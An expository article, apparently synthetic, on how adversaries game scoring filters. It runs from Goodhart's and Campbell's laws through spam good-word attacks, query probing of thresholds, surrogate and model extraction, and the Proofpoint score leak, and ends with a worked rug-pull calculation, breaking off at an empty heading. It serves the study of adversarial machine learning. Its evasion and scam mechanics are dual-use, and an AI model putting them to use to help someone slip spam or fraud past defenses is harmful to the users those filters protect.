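# How adversaries game the signals that a detection filter scores

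## What a scoring filter measures and what it means to game it

A detection filter is a program that passes or blocks incoming items. Email providers use filters against spam, banks use them against fraudulent payments, and app stores use them against malicious software. A filter cannot directly observe whether an item is harmful, so it measures properties of the item or its history, such as the words in an email or the age of an account. These properties are called signals, or features in machine learning. The filter combines them into a number, the score, and passes or blocks the item depending on which side of a cutoff, the threshold, the score falls.

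Gaming a filter means changing a signal without changing the property that the signal stands for. People who send harmful items have a reason to learn which signals count and to change exactly those. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) recount in *Adversarial Classification* that simple statistical spam filters worked well until spammers began to insert innocent words into their emails and to break up suspicious words with stray punctuation. Filter designers caught those tricks, and the spammers moved on to new ones.

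### From signals to a decision

Take a toy spam filter with three signals: whether the recipient has ever written to the sender, how many words typical of office mail the message contains ("agenda", "invoice"), and how many links it contains. The filter adds them up with fixed weights:

score = 3 × prior contact + 1 × office words − 2 × links

A higher score means a more legitimate-looking email, and the filter passes anything that scores 2 or more.

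| Email | Prior contact | Office words | Links | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague's message | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | pass |
| A stranger's job application, with a link to her portfolio | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | block |
| A spam message | 0 | 0 | 2 | −4 | block |
| The same spam with six office words added | 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 | pass |

The filter makes both possible errors here. It blocks an honest email (a false positive, since "positive" in this field means "harmful") and passes a harmful one (a false negative). Moving the threshold makes one error less likely and the other more likely. At a threshold of 0, the job application gets through, but the spammer needs only four office words instead of six. At 3, the spammer needs seven, but the job application is still blocked.

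The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Dalvi and colleagues show that a filter that estimates probabilities should block an item when the odds that it is harmful exceed a certain ratio. The numerator is the value of passing an honest item minus the value of blocking it, and the denominator is the value of blocking a harmful item minus the value of passing it. Suppose that every correct decision has a value of 1, passing a spam email has a value of −1, and blocking an honest email has a value of −9. The ratio is then (1 + 9) / (1 + 1) = 5, so the filter should block an email only if it is more than five times as likely to be spam as not.

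The weights come from past data. Dalvi and colleagues use naive Bayes, which treats the signals as independent of one another within each class, so their contributions to the score add up. Each contribution is the logarithm of the ratio between the frequency of the signal's value among harmful items and its frequency among honest ones, so training the filter amounts to counting how often each value occurs in each class. A higher score therefore means more harmful, the reverse of the toy filter. If "agenda" appears in 20% of honest emails and 2% of spam, its presence multiplies the odds that an email is honest by ten.

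### Signals are proxies

A spam filter treats the word "agenda" as a sign that an email is legitimate because, when the training emails were collected, office workers used it often and spammers had no reason to. The word itself doesn't make an email legitimate, and its weight only reflects how the two groups wrote when no filter rewarded them for using it.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) models a person's signals as a function of the decision rule. The training data contain the signals people produce when the rule is zero, which the paper calls an "unincentivized distribution". Once the rule is in force, people choose their signals in response to it, but standard estimation treats the two sets of signals as the same.

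Björkegren and colleagues study phone use in Kenya, where digital lenders set credit limits based on how applicants use their phones. Using data from an app they built, the three economists confirmed that habits such as the number of outgoing calls predict income. But making more calls does not make anyone richer, and as this kind of lending spread, borrowers learned which habits would raise their limits. In a simpler example they cite, officials added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census, and people then under-reported owning one by 16% on a follow-up survey to look less wealthy than they were.

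### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The general observation is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England. In the early 1970s central banks began to set monetary targets. Each chose the measure of the money supply that had until then shown the steadiest relationship with national income, and so with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In his own account, which circulates online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart accepts that the oil shock and other upheavals would have weakened them anyway, but he was struck that the breakdowns looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, he proposed the law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once pressure is put on it for control. He recalls that he meant it as a throwaway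 line, based on "some limited empirical observation" and no deeper analysis. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording from 1997, though later writers often credit it to Goodhart.

Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, had made a closely related point a little earlier. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) in Hungary in May 1974. According to his law, the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and "the more apt it will be to distort and corrupt the social processes" that it monitors.

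Campbell admits that his examples, reprinted in full in Campbell (2011), are mostly anecdotal, but one comes close to a natural experiment. In Chicago, elaborate precautions protected the vote count and very few protected the census, yet people trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had used the census figures for political decisions. The census was more reliable because no one gained by faking it. Similarly, no one gains by faking a filter's training data before the filter goes into service.

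Goodhart's law covers an indicator's loss of reliability, and the second half of Campbell's law adds that pursuing the indicator can damage the thing it measures. In Campbell's police example, some departments came under pressure over their clearance rates, the proportion of crimes solved. The easy response was to leave complaints unrecorded. A worse one grew out of plea bargaining, in which a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including, on the evidence Campbell cites, ones he had not committed.

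### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Both laws are loose enough to cover several different mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four. The paper's model has the basic structure of a filter. A regulator has a true goal but can observe only a proxy for it, and permits whatever scores above a threshold on the proxy.

- In the regressional variant the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so picking high scores also picks lucky noise, and the emails with the top scores are on average less legitimate than those scores suggest.
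- In the extremal variant selection pushes items into a range where the old relationship no longer holds, such as emails with two hundred office words, which no honest sender in the training data ever wrote.
- In the causal variant the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher raises grades by rewriting them.
- In the adversarial variant another agent, with goals of its own, brings about the collapse.

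Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial Goodhart into two families. In the first, adversarial misalignment, the agent needs no reward from the regulator. It already wants something the regulator does not, learns what the regulator selects on, and makes that selection work in its favour. In their simple model, the regulator's proxy is the regulator's goal plus X, a term that raises the score but is unrelated to that goal. The agent then pushes on its own goal multiplied by X. If X averages zero, this product is uncorrelated with the agent's goal across all items. But the regulator keeps only high scorers, which tend to have a high X, and among those the product does correlate with the agent's goal. The agent's effort therefore works only because the regulator applies a threshold afterwards. In the toy filter, X is the office words that carry no office business, and padding an advertisement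 with them would be pointless if there were no filter.

The second family, the cobra effect, is named after a story, perhaps only a legend, that the authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The regulator creates the motive by attaching a reward to the proxy, and agents who had no conflict with the regulator start to pursue the proxy instead of the goal. In the normal form of the effect, they find a cause of the proxy that had been constant or unobserved and change it. If the job applicant from the table learns why her email vanished and pads her next one with office words, she is responding to an incentive the filter created, and those words lose a little more of their value as evidence.

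The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category, and that it describes a kind of agent while the other variants describe statistical patterns. The objection is fair, since Manheim and Garrabrant themselves write that the misaligned agent works by creating extremal effects, worsening regressional ones or intervening causally. Calling an attack on a filter "adversarial" therefore identifies the kind of agent behind it, but one still has to find out which of those three mechanisms the agent is using.

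El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and that long tails, meaning a real chance of very large gaps, favour the strong form. An adversary trying to get past a filter deliberately seeks very large gaps.

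### Poisoning, drift and improvement

Three other things can look like gaming from the filter's side, and each calls for a different response.

Poisoning corrupts the data from which the filter learns. A spammer who opens accounts with an email provider, sends himself spam full of office words and marks it as legitimate is trying to change the filter's weights. A spammer who only pads his emails is exploiting the existing weights. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) makes the same distinction. It assumes that historical data are clean and future data are manipulated, whereas other researchers have studied how to get truthful reports into the training data. The distinction is less clear once a provider retrains its filter on recent mail, because the training set then includes emails that were written to game the earlier filter.

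Drift is change that nobody aims at the filter. Suppose that 1 in 100 emails with six office words is spam. If more people start working from home, the number of such emails may double while the proportion of spam among them stays at 1 in 100. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and the filter's old weights still work fairly well after it. If spammers start padding their emails with office words, the proportion rises, perhaps to 40 in 100, and the weight on office words is now wrong. Learning methods for concept drift let even the relationship between office words and spam change over time, but Dalvi and colleagues point out that these methods are not enough because they "do not allow this change to be a function of the classifier itself".

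Hennessy and Goodhart's model makes that dependence explicit. Suppose a signal has weight *β*, and shifting it by an amount *a* adds *βa* to an agent's score but lowers the agent's payoff by (*c*/2)·*a*². The agent does best at *a* = *β*/*c*, where the gain from a little more shift equals the loss, and the score rises by *β*²/*c*. Doubling the weight therefore doubles the shift and quadruples the rise in score. Other things equal, agents shift the most heavily weighted signals furthest. Drift has no such pattern, since people who work from home do not choose their words according to the weight a filter puts on "agenda". Computer scientists study the dependence as strategic classification, the theory of classifiers whose subjects see the rule and change their signals in response.

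Improvement is a change in the signal that comes from a change in the underlying property. *Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard comparison between a student who learns the material and one who perfects test-taking tricks. Both get higher marks, and a filter that reads only the marks cannot distinguish them. Campbell describes a case from Texarkana in which private contractors, paid according to the test gains of the schoolchildren they tutored, taught them the answers to items on the final test. The contractors replied that the agreed goal had been a higher score on that test, a defence that works only if the score and the learning are the same thing.

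Laufer and colleagues imagine a competent law graduate who takes golf lessons because elite firms hire people who fit in, and playing golf is associated with fitting in. From the firm's perspective, she has gamed the interview. But if the firm values golf as a marker of social class, it is selecting for a property it shouldn't, and the lessons may be justified. We can identify gaming from facts about signals and properties, but to judge whether it was wrong, we also have to consider what the filter is for.

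### What an opponent needs

An opponent has to know something about a filter's signals to game it deliberately. Dalvi and colleagues observe that only the signals the filter measures matter, so the adversary can leave everything else about the item alone. Their analysis assumes the adversary knows the filter completely, including the probabilities behind each weight. They grant that this is unlikely in practice, but think it plausible that each side can make a rough guess about the other. A rough guess would be enough against the toy filter, because a spammer who suspects that businesslike vocabulary helps does not need to know that each word is worth exactly one point.

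Knowing which signals a filter scores helps a spammer only if he can change them. He can type six office words in seconds. Prior contact counts three times as much as a word, but it records something the recipient did, so the spammer cannot create it by editing his email.

The change must also preserve what the adversary gains from the item. Deleting both links would raise the spam's score from −4 to 0, so it would need only two office words instead of six, but the spammer makes his money through those links. Dalvi and colleagues include this limit in their model. The adversary changes an item only when he gains more from fooling the filter than he loses by making the change, and a spammer will not alter his emails so much that they stop selling the product. Adding the six words leaves the advertisement and both links intact.

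## How an opponent finds out what the filter scores

Dalvi and colleagues assumed an adversary who knows the filter completely, but real opponents start with far less knowledge. They can read what the filter's operator publishes, collect public data that resemble its training data, compare blocked items with ones that got through, send test items of their own, and sometimes read the scores themselves. The later methods listed here require more access but usually make the filter much easier to game.

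### Published criteria and public data

Some operators have to disclose part of their rule. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) considers organisations, such as lenders and insurers, that must explain a rejection to the person they reject. An applicant learns something from each explanation about what counted against him, and someone who collects enough explanations and decisions can train a surrogate, his own copy of the filter. The paper looks for truthful explanations that don't let an attacker build an accurate surrogate from a few queries (items submitted to see how the filter classifies them).

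Even without explanations, an adversary can often approximate the list of candidate signals from publications, case studies of similar systems or an educated guess, as Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) note in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*. For spam, a dictionary is a good starting list.

A spammer who knows that a filter scores words still doesn't know which words help. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how much a spammer could learn about this from public data alone. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages from before May 2004, which volunteer Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. The messages yielded almost 290,000 signals, mostly words but also some properties of the email headers. One filter used naive Bayes. The other used maximum entropy, which also adds up weighted signals but chooses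 all the weights together to best separate spam from legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek set each filter's threshold to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high figure that they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes.

They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message fell 1 short of passing. A word worth 0.01 covers 1% of that distance, and a list of words worth 1 in total gets half of the blocked spam through.

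Adding random dictionary words backfired because the average one counted slightly towards spam. Under naive Bayes, adding 132 of them would have doubled the median spam's distance from passing the filter. Most email was spam by then, and many spammers were already padding their messages with random words.

Words that are common in ordinary English worked better. Lowd and Meek took them from Reuters news articles, written and spoken British English, and 1992 USENET discussion groups. A spammer would have needed to append a large number of these words to an advertisement, between 845 and 2,110 depending on the collection and the filter.

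The best guesses came from comparing public samples of ordinary English and spam. Spam is easy to obtain, so a spammer can rank words by how much more often they occur in ordinary English than in spam. Using the top words from such a ranking, the spammer needed 112 to 257 words against naive Bayes and 149 to 735 against maximum entropy. The method works because naive Bayes computes its weights from nearly the same ratio. A spammer with the filter's training data and settings could reproduce its weights exactly, but Reuters articles from 1987 were a good enough substitute to produce the 112-word list.

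Without feedback from the filter, an opponent cannot tell which public source to use, because the best one depends on the type of filter. The Reuters list was the best of the four against naive Bayes and the worst against maximum entropy, and the USENET list was the reverse.

### Testing words on the filter

A spammer with an account behind the filter can send it two emails that differ in one word. If the filter blocks only one of them, the word matters. In 2004, John Graham-Cumming proposed a larger version of this test, in which the spammer sends thousands of copies of a message, each with a few random words added, and reuses the combinations that get through. Lowd and Meek point out that if the message is so obviously spam that a few added words can't get it through, the filter blocks every copy and the spammer learns very little.

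Their solution is to test words on a message that is already close to the threshold. The spammer takes a legitimate email that passes and a spam email that doesn't, and turns the first into the second one word at a time, sending each version to his test account. At some point the verdict changes. The last two versions differ by a single word, and the later one is usually only just on the blocked side. Even a mildly helpful word can now tip it back. He adds dictionary words to it one at a time and keeps each word that makes it pass. Lowd and Meek call this the First-N attack, because it stops after the first *N* good words. (A monotone classifier, in which adding content never makes an item look more legitimate, would leave nothing for this search to find.)

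A longer search, Best-N, looks for the strongest good words. The spammer adds one spam-like word to the barely blocked message and then retries his good words. Any that still get the message through must outweigh the spam-like word. He repeats this with other spam-like words to narrow the list.

The table shows how many words it takes to get the median blocked spam past the filter. Ranges cover the four public collections, and the figures in brackets are the number of queries needed to find the words.

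| How the spammer picks words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | backfires | backfires |
| Common English words | 898–1,920 (0) | 845–2,110 (0) |
| Common in English, rare in spam | 112–257 (0) | 149–735 (0) |
| First-N | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best-N | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

According to Lowd and Meek's abstract, adding 30 words gets half of the blocked spam past either filter. Finding those words takes about 62,000 queries against naive Bayes. Many spammers would probably prefer the First-N method, which needs roughly a twentieth as many queries but produces a list about twice as long. The choice depends on volume. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 queries reasonable for someone who wants to deliver 10 million emails, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

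At the same rate of blocked legitimate mail, the maximum-entropy filter let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it was easier to game with queries because it had learned some very large weights. Its strongest legitimate signal moved the median blocked spam 63% of the way to passing, compared with 13% for the strongest signal in naive Bayes. The average legitimate signal moved it about 2% of the way in both filters, so a spammer gained far more from the large weights by searching for them than by guessing. When Lowd and Meek retrained the filter to favour smaller weights, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to game than naive Bayes. Shrinking the weights further would have made it less accurate on ordinary mail.

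### Measuring the weights

A good-word list shows which signals help, and only roughly by how much. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, ask how many queries an opponent needs to find the cheapest item that passes, or one nearly as cheap. They assume that he knows the signals, can submit any combination of signal values, and sees whether the filter passes or blocks it. He starts with one item of each kind. He also has an ideal item *x*\*, the one he would send if there were no filter, and every departure from it costs him something:

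cost(*x*) = Σ *aᵢ* · |*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*\*|

Here *aᵢ* is the manipulation cost of changing signal *i* by one unit. Lowd and Meek call a class of filters learnable if the opponent can always find a passing item with the lowest manipulation cost, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of signals and the length of the numbers involved. They also define a weaker version, in which the item's manipulation cost may be up to *k* times the minimum.

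A filter might score user accounts on two continuous signals, age in weeks and total hours logged in, and pass an account if 4 × weeks + hours is at least 40. The opponent can't see this rule but has a blocked account (2 weeks, 12 hours) and knows of one that passes (10 weeks, 20 hours).

1. He changes the blocked account into the passing one, one signal at a time. At 10 weeks and 12 hours it already passes. He now has a pair that differs only in age, so he knows that age counts and in which direction.
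2. He halves the interval between 2 and 10 weeks again and again. The filter blocks 6 weeks and passes 8, then passes 7 and blocks 6.5. The search closes in on 7.
3. He moves one week past that point, to 8 weeks and 12 hours, and reduces the hours until the filter blocks the account. This happens just below 8 hours, so one week is worth four hours.

The opponent never learns the numbers 4, 1 and 40, but he doesn't need them, because a filter with all three doubled would make the same decisions. His account needs either five more weeks or 20 more hours to pass. If a week costs him $3 and an hour costs $1, he would spend $15 on the weeks or $20 on the hours. A mix would cost between $15 and $20, so he changes only the account's age.

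The same procedure works for any number of continuous signals, with one extra line search for each. Lowd and Meek prove that if a filter adds up weighted continuous signals and the opponent's costs have the form above, he can get as close to the minimum cost as he likes with polynomially many queries.

Yes-or-no signals are harder to work out, because the opponent can't adjust one gradually until the score reaches the threshold. Suppose three such signals are worth 3, 5 and 9 points, and a fourth is worth half a point. If the threshold is 12.5, the fourth signal matters, because the first and third add up to 12 and the extra half point brings the score to the threshold. If the threshold is 13.5, the fourth never changes the decision, because the other three can total 12 or 14 but nothing in between. One can check every combination of three signals by hand, but each further signal doubles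 the number of combinations. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a given signal ever matters is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

This protects the filter's designer very little, because the opponent doesn't have to understand every signal. He can start from an item that passes, undo every change he can without getting it blocked, and then look for single changes that can replace two of the remaining ones. Lowd and Meek prove that when no such replacement is left, the item has at most twice as many changes as the best possible one, provided that every change is equally undesirable to him.

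In Lowd and Meek's experiments on the Hotmail filters, it did better than that. Half of the disguised emails came within 17% of the minimum number of changed words, and the worst needed 50% more than the minimum. With a 23,000-word dictionary, the median disguise took 23 changed words and 261,000 queries against naive Bayes, and 10 words and 119,000 queries against maximum entropy. When they limited the spammer to 1,000 words picked at random, the median number of queries fell to 23,000 against naive Bayes and 9,000 against maximum entropy, while the number of changed words rose only to 31 and 12.

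### A rough copy is enough

An opponent can also use his queries to train a surrogate for the filter and then experiment on the surrogate. He can query it as often as he likes, and the filter's operator never sees those queries. Sethi and Kantardzic tested how good the surrogate has to be. Their simulated adversary knows the signals and their ranges but nothing about the type of filter or its training data. He repeatedly picks one point that passed and one that the filter blocked, goes to the midpoint between them, takes a random step sideways and queries the filter there. Most of these queries land near the boundary between passed and blocked points. After 1,000 queries, he trains a simple linear classifier on the filter's verdicts and uses it to generate 2,000 attack points.

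A surrogate can be wrong about most of what the filter does and still produce attack points that pass, as long as it is right about some region where items pass. Across ten datasets, an average of 91% of the attack points passed when the surrogate and the target filter were both linear. On a network-intrusion dataset where the original filter was 99% accurate, the surrogate classified only 55% of the original data correctly, yet 93% of its attack points passed. On another dataset, the surrogate was right 42% of the time, worse than a coin toss, and 99% of its attack points passed.

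These figures overstate how well surrogates work, though. Sethi and Kantardzic also tried a simpler attack, which builds no surrogate and stays close to points that have already passed, and it succeeded 98% of the time. In the intrusion data, 91% of its exploratory queries also passed. The filter evidently treated large parts of the signal space as legitimate, so even an attack based on a poor surrogate would rarely fail.

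The surrogate attack produced more varied points than the simpler attack. When the defender blacklisted known attack points and anything close to them, the blacklist stopped 45% of the simpler attack's new points on average, but in eight of the ten datasets it stopped none of the surrogate attack's.

The linear surrogate did worse against filters of other types. On the intrusion data, 54% of its attack points passed a decision tree, and 27% passed a random forest, which combines many trees. Against a decision tree trained on spam data, only 11% passed. That tree relied on a few key signals, and queries spread evenly over all 57 signals mostly missed them. But when Sethi and Kantardzic uploaded the same spam data to Google's Cloud Prediction service, which did not disclose its model type, every attack point passed, even though the surrogate was only 48% accurate.

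Copying a neural network exactly is much harder. In recent years cryptographers have tried to do it from the network's verdicts alone. Many networks consist of units that switch on or off depending on their input, and the decision boundary bends where a unit switches. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) describes an attack by Carlini and colleagues that collects many points where the boundary bends, works out which belong to the same unit and recovers the weights layer by layer. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the first method of this kind, from 2024, took exponential time, and that a later one needed only polynomial time and polynomially many queries.

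*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes the second claim. In deep networks some units almost never switch, and finding an input that switches one can take exponentially many queries. If a unit never switches, no number of queries will recover it. The paper proposes a way to handle such units, but it may not produce an exact copy. This is a serious obstacle to stealing the network, but it matters much less to a spammer, because a unit that stays in one state for nearly every input puts hardly any bends in the boundary he is trying to cross.

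### Leaked scores

A verdict gives the opponent one bit of information. A score gives him an equation. Kumar and Mehta (2017), in *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning*, summarise attacks by Tramèr and colleagues on commercial prediction services that returned a confidence value with each answer. For logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, that value is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w·x* + *β*))

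where *w* stands for the weights, *x* for the signals and *β* for a constant. Anyone can reverse this formula to obtain *w·x* + *β*. With *d* signals there are *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 queries are enough to solve for all of them. If the account filter displayed its scores, the opponent would see 20 for his own account, 24 for one a week older and 21 for one with an extra hour. He could read off the weights, 4 and 1, without any searching. When the service hid its confidence values, extraction still worked but took up to 100 times as many queries.

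The security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers copied Proofpoint's commercial email filter and spoke about it at the DerbyCon conference in 2019. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) describes how they collected emails with the scores that the filter had put in the message headers, then trained a "copy-cat model" on them. According to *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (NIST, 2020), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker could use such a copy to write malicious emails that score well.

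Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains how outsiders could see the scores. If a customer's own mail server returned a message because the recipient did not exist, the header containing the scores could go back to the sender with it. The company advised customers to reject mail for unknown recipients earlier and said they could also remove the header. It rated the problem low in severity, at 3.7 on the standard ten-point scale. The copied score was an intermediate one that the product did not use directly to block spam. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers ran a second engine that adjusted its scores in real time for each recipient.

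AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, states that the researchers then bypassed the live system. Proofpoint's reply lists the conditions the attack depends on but does not directly deny the bypass. Neither account gives a success rate. The case is good evidence that scores can leak and that outsiders can build a surrogate from them, but much weaker evidence about how many malicious emails would have reached an inbox.

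### How realistic the query model is

Lowd and Meek call their query model an idealization. It assumes that the opponent knows which signals the filter scores, can build any item he wants to test, and sees the filter's verdict, though each of these assumptions can fail.

Lowd and Meek's experiments already relax the first assumption. The simulated spammer could change only words in the body of the email, while the filter also scored subject lines and headers. In 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy, turning the legitimate email's body into the spam's never changed the verdict, because the other signals already determined it, so the search could not begin. Lowd and Meek expect that a real spammer would get around this by adjusting the subject line or starting from a different pair of emails. That seems right for spam, where examples are plentiful,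 but less so for a filter when outsiders rarely see the items it passes.

The second assumption is the weakest for many filters. To test a 6.5-week-old account, as in the account example, a real opponent has to wait that long or buy one, and he cannot undo hours that an account has already spent online. Sethi and Kantardzic's experiments avoid this difficulty because their attack points are lists of signal values, which nobody had to turn into working emails or network connections. Some of those lists may describe items that could not exist or would no longer do harm.

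Unsuitable queries also produce poor copies. In an experiment in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the attacker copied a medical image classifier by querying it with images very different from its training data, and the copy was about 40% accurate at best. The intrusion data suggest that such a poor copy may still be good enough for gaming, but the opponent would have to test it on the real filter to find out.

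The third assumption holds for any email provider that lets the public open accounts, since a spammer can send messages to himself and see where they land. It is less likely to hold when the filter protects a private company. Proofpoint's returned messages mattered because they showed outsiders what they could not normally see. Even with a test account, the spammer sees only the verdict for that account at that moment. The operator can limit the spammer's queries or retrain the filter before he finishes testing. If the filter adjusts its scores for each recipient, an email that passes when sent to his own account may still fail when sent to his target.

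## How an opponent chooses which signals to change

An opponent who knows what a filter scores still has to choose among many possible changes. These differ in how much they raise the score and in their manipulation cost, which can be money, effort or lost sales. Dalvi and colleagues assume that he looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets his item past the threshold, and makes them only if that cost is less than passing is worth to him.

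### The cheapest disguise

Suppose that a blocked email is 5 points short of the threshold and the spammer can make three changes:

| Change | Points gained | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 5 |

Change C closes the gap on its own at a cost of 5. A and B together also close it, at a cost of 3, but neither is enough alone. The spammer therefore makes changes A and B, provided that a delivered email is worth more than 3 to him. If it is worth only 2, either option would cost more than he gains, so he leaves the email as it is.

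Dalvi and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem. Let *δᵢ* be 1 if the spammer makes change *i* and 0 if he doesn't. He then minimises

Σ *costᵢ* · *δᵢ*, subject to Σ *gainᵢ* · *δᵢ* ≥ *gap*

The opponent picks at most one new value for each signal. The gains from these changes add up because the filter is naive Bayes. Dalvi and colleagues call the resulting item the minimum cost camouflage.

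Taking the changes in order of points per unit of cost can cost the spammer more than necessary. That order is B (2), A (1.5), then C (1.2). It gives the cheapest choice for a gap of 5, but for a gap of 6 the spammer would buy all three for 8 when C alone is enough and costs 5. In general, finding the cheapest set of changes is NP-hard, because it is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, the puzzle of choosing what to pack under a weight limit.

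In practice, rounding each change's gain to a whole number of points removes most of the difficulty. The spammer can then work out the easiest way to gain 1 point, 2 points and so on up to the gap, considering one signal at first and then adding the others one by one. In the slowest of Dalvi and colleagues' experiments, this took about half a second per email on average.

The spammer can also rule out some emails as not worth disguising, without any search. In the example, the most efficient change gains 2 points per unit of cost, so closing a gap of 5 points must cost at least 2.5. If a delivered email is worth only 2 to him, he can skip it. For this reason, emails that score very badly are often not worth disguising.

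### The spam experiments

Dalvi and colleagues tested the strategy on two email collections. The larger one, Ling-Spam, contains 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. A delivered spam message was worth 20 to the simulated spammer, who could disguise his messages in one of three ways:

- He could add words at a cost of 1 each, which is a good-word attack by someone who already knows every weight.
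- He could add words but pay 0.1 per character, so long words cost more.
- He could replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, at a cost of 1 each.

The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages got through when blocking an honest email counted as ten times worse than letting a spam message through. The last column is for an "adversary-aware" filter, which Dalvi and colleagues designed for mail that spammers have already disguised.

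| What the spammer does | Ordinary naive Bayes | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not reported |
| Adds words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, paying by length | 477 | 94 |
| Swaps in synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The spammer got all of the spam past the ordinary filter by adding at most 20 words to each message. Replacing words with synonyms was less effective against this filter, probably because each word has only a few synonyms, and those may not be words the filter treats as legitimate. On the other collection, where spam made up more than half the mail, the harm from the ordinary filter's mistakes outweighed the benefit of its correct decisions.

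These experiments show what a fully informed spammer could do to a filter that stays the same. They are weaker evidence of what a real spammer would do, because Dalvi and colleagues chose the costs and the value of 20 themselves. The synonym test, for example, assigns the same cost to replacing any word, although a real spammer might lose more sales by dropping "free" than by dropping another word.

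### A filter built for disguised spam

The adversary-aware filter works backwards from the email it receives. A message *x′* may be something an honest sender wrote, or it may have started as a different message *x* that a spammer disguised. To find the probability that spam would arrive in the form *x′*, the filter adds up the probabilities of all the originals that would have led there:

*P*ₐ(*x′* | spam) = Σ *P*(*x* | spam), over every *x* that the spammer would turn into *x′*

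The probability that an honest sender wrote *x′* stays the same because, in the model, honest senders don't disguise their emails. An email now looks suspicious if it sits just past the threshold and is padded with the words a spammer would choose. Checking every possible original would take too long, so the filter mostly checks originals that differ from *x′* in a single signal. This was accurate enough in the experiments.

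The adversary-aware filter also blocked fewer legitimate emails. On the Ling-Spam dataset, it blocked none when spammers added words and one when they substituted synonyms, while the ordinary filter blocked two. Dalvi and colleagues explain that a spammer is unlikely to send spam unaltered, so an email that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be legitimate than it seems.

This reasoning is risky because if an email looks like obvious spam and a spammer could easily have disguised it, the formula gives a probability of zero that a spammer sent it, and the filter lets it through. A spammer who never learned the weights, or one who had heard how the new filter worked, could therefore get through without disguising the email. The experiments did not include such spammers, because every simulated spammer chose the best disguise against the ordinary filter. Dalvi and colleagues list imprecise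 knowledge as a problem for future work.

In one experiment, a spammer and a spam filter took turns adapting to each other. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model to imitate the filter's latest decisions, then disguised his mail to get past that model. When he could only add words, the contest never settled. The words he added became common in spam and stopped helping to disguise his mail, so he dropped them in the next round. Once they were rare in spam again, they became useful and he went back to them. As a result, the filter's performance alternated between two levels.

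### Liquidity pools and rug pulls

Scam crypto tokens let researchers study opponents with real costs and profits. The tokens trade on blockchains, which are public ledgers, so researchers can see who sold what and for how much.

A token is a unit of digital currency that almost anyone can create. To make a new token tradable, its creator usually sets up a liquidity pool, a reserve that holds the new token together with an established one, such as Ethereum's own currency, ether (ETH). People buy from the pool and sell to it, so nobody has to find a trading partner. Most pools set their prices by keeping the product of the two reserves constant:

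*x* · *y* = *k*

For example, a creator makes 4.75 million tokens, puts 1 million of them into a pool with 10 ETH and keeps the rest. The product of the two amounts in the pool is 10 million, and trades must keep it constant. Buyers attracted by his advertising then pay in 30 ETH. The pool now holds 40 ETH, so it must hold 250,000 tokens, and the buyers have received the other 750,000. The creator then sells his 3.75 million tokens to the pool, which leaves it with 4 million tokens and 2.5 ETH. He has taken out 37.5 ETH after putting in 10. If the buyers all sold now, they would get back about 0.4 of their 30 ETH.

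This is a rug pull, a scam in which the people behind a token attract buyers' money and then drain the pool. They can also drain it without selling anything, by using liquidity provider (LP) tokens. Whoever supplies a pool receives these tokens, which can be redeemed for a share of the reserves. If the creator in the example had kept his LP tokens, he could have redeemed them for all 40 ETH. Legitimate projects often "burn" (destroy) their LP tokens or lock them for a fixed time to show that they can't drain the pool this way.

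### Splitting the sale and hiding the seller

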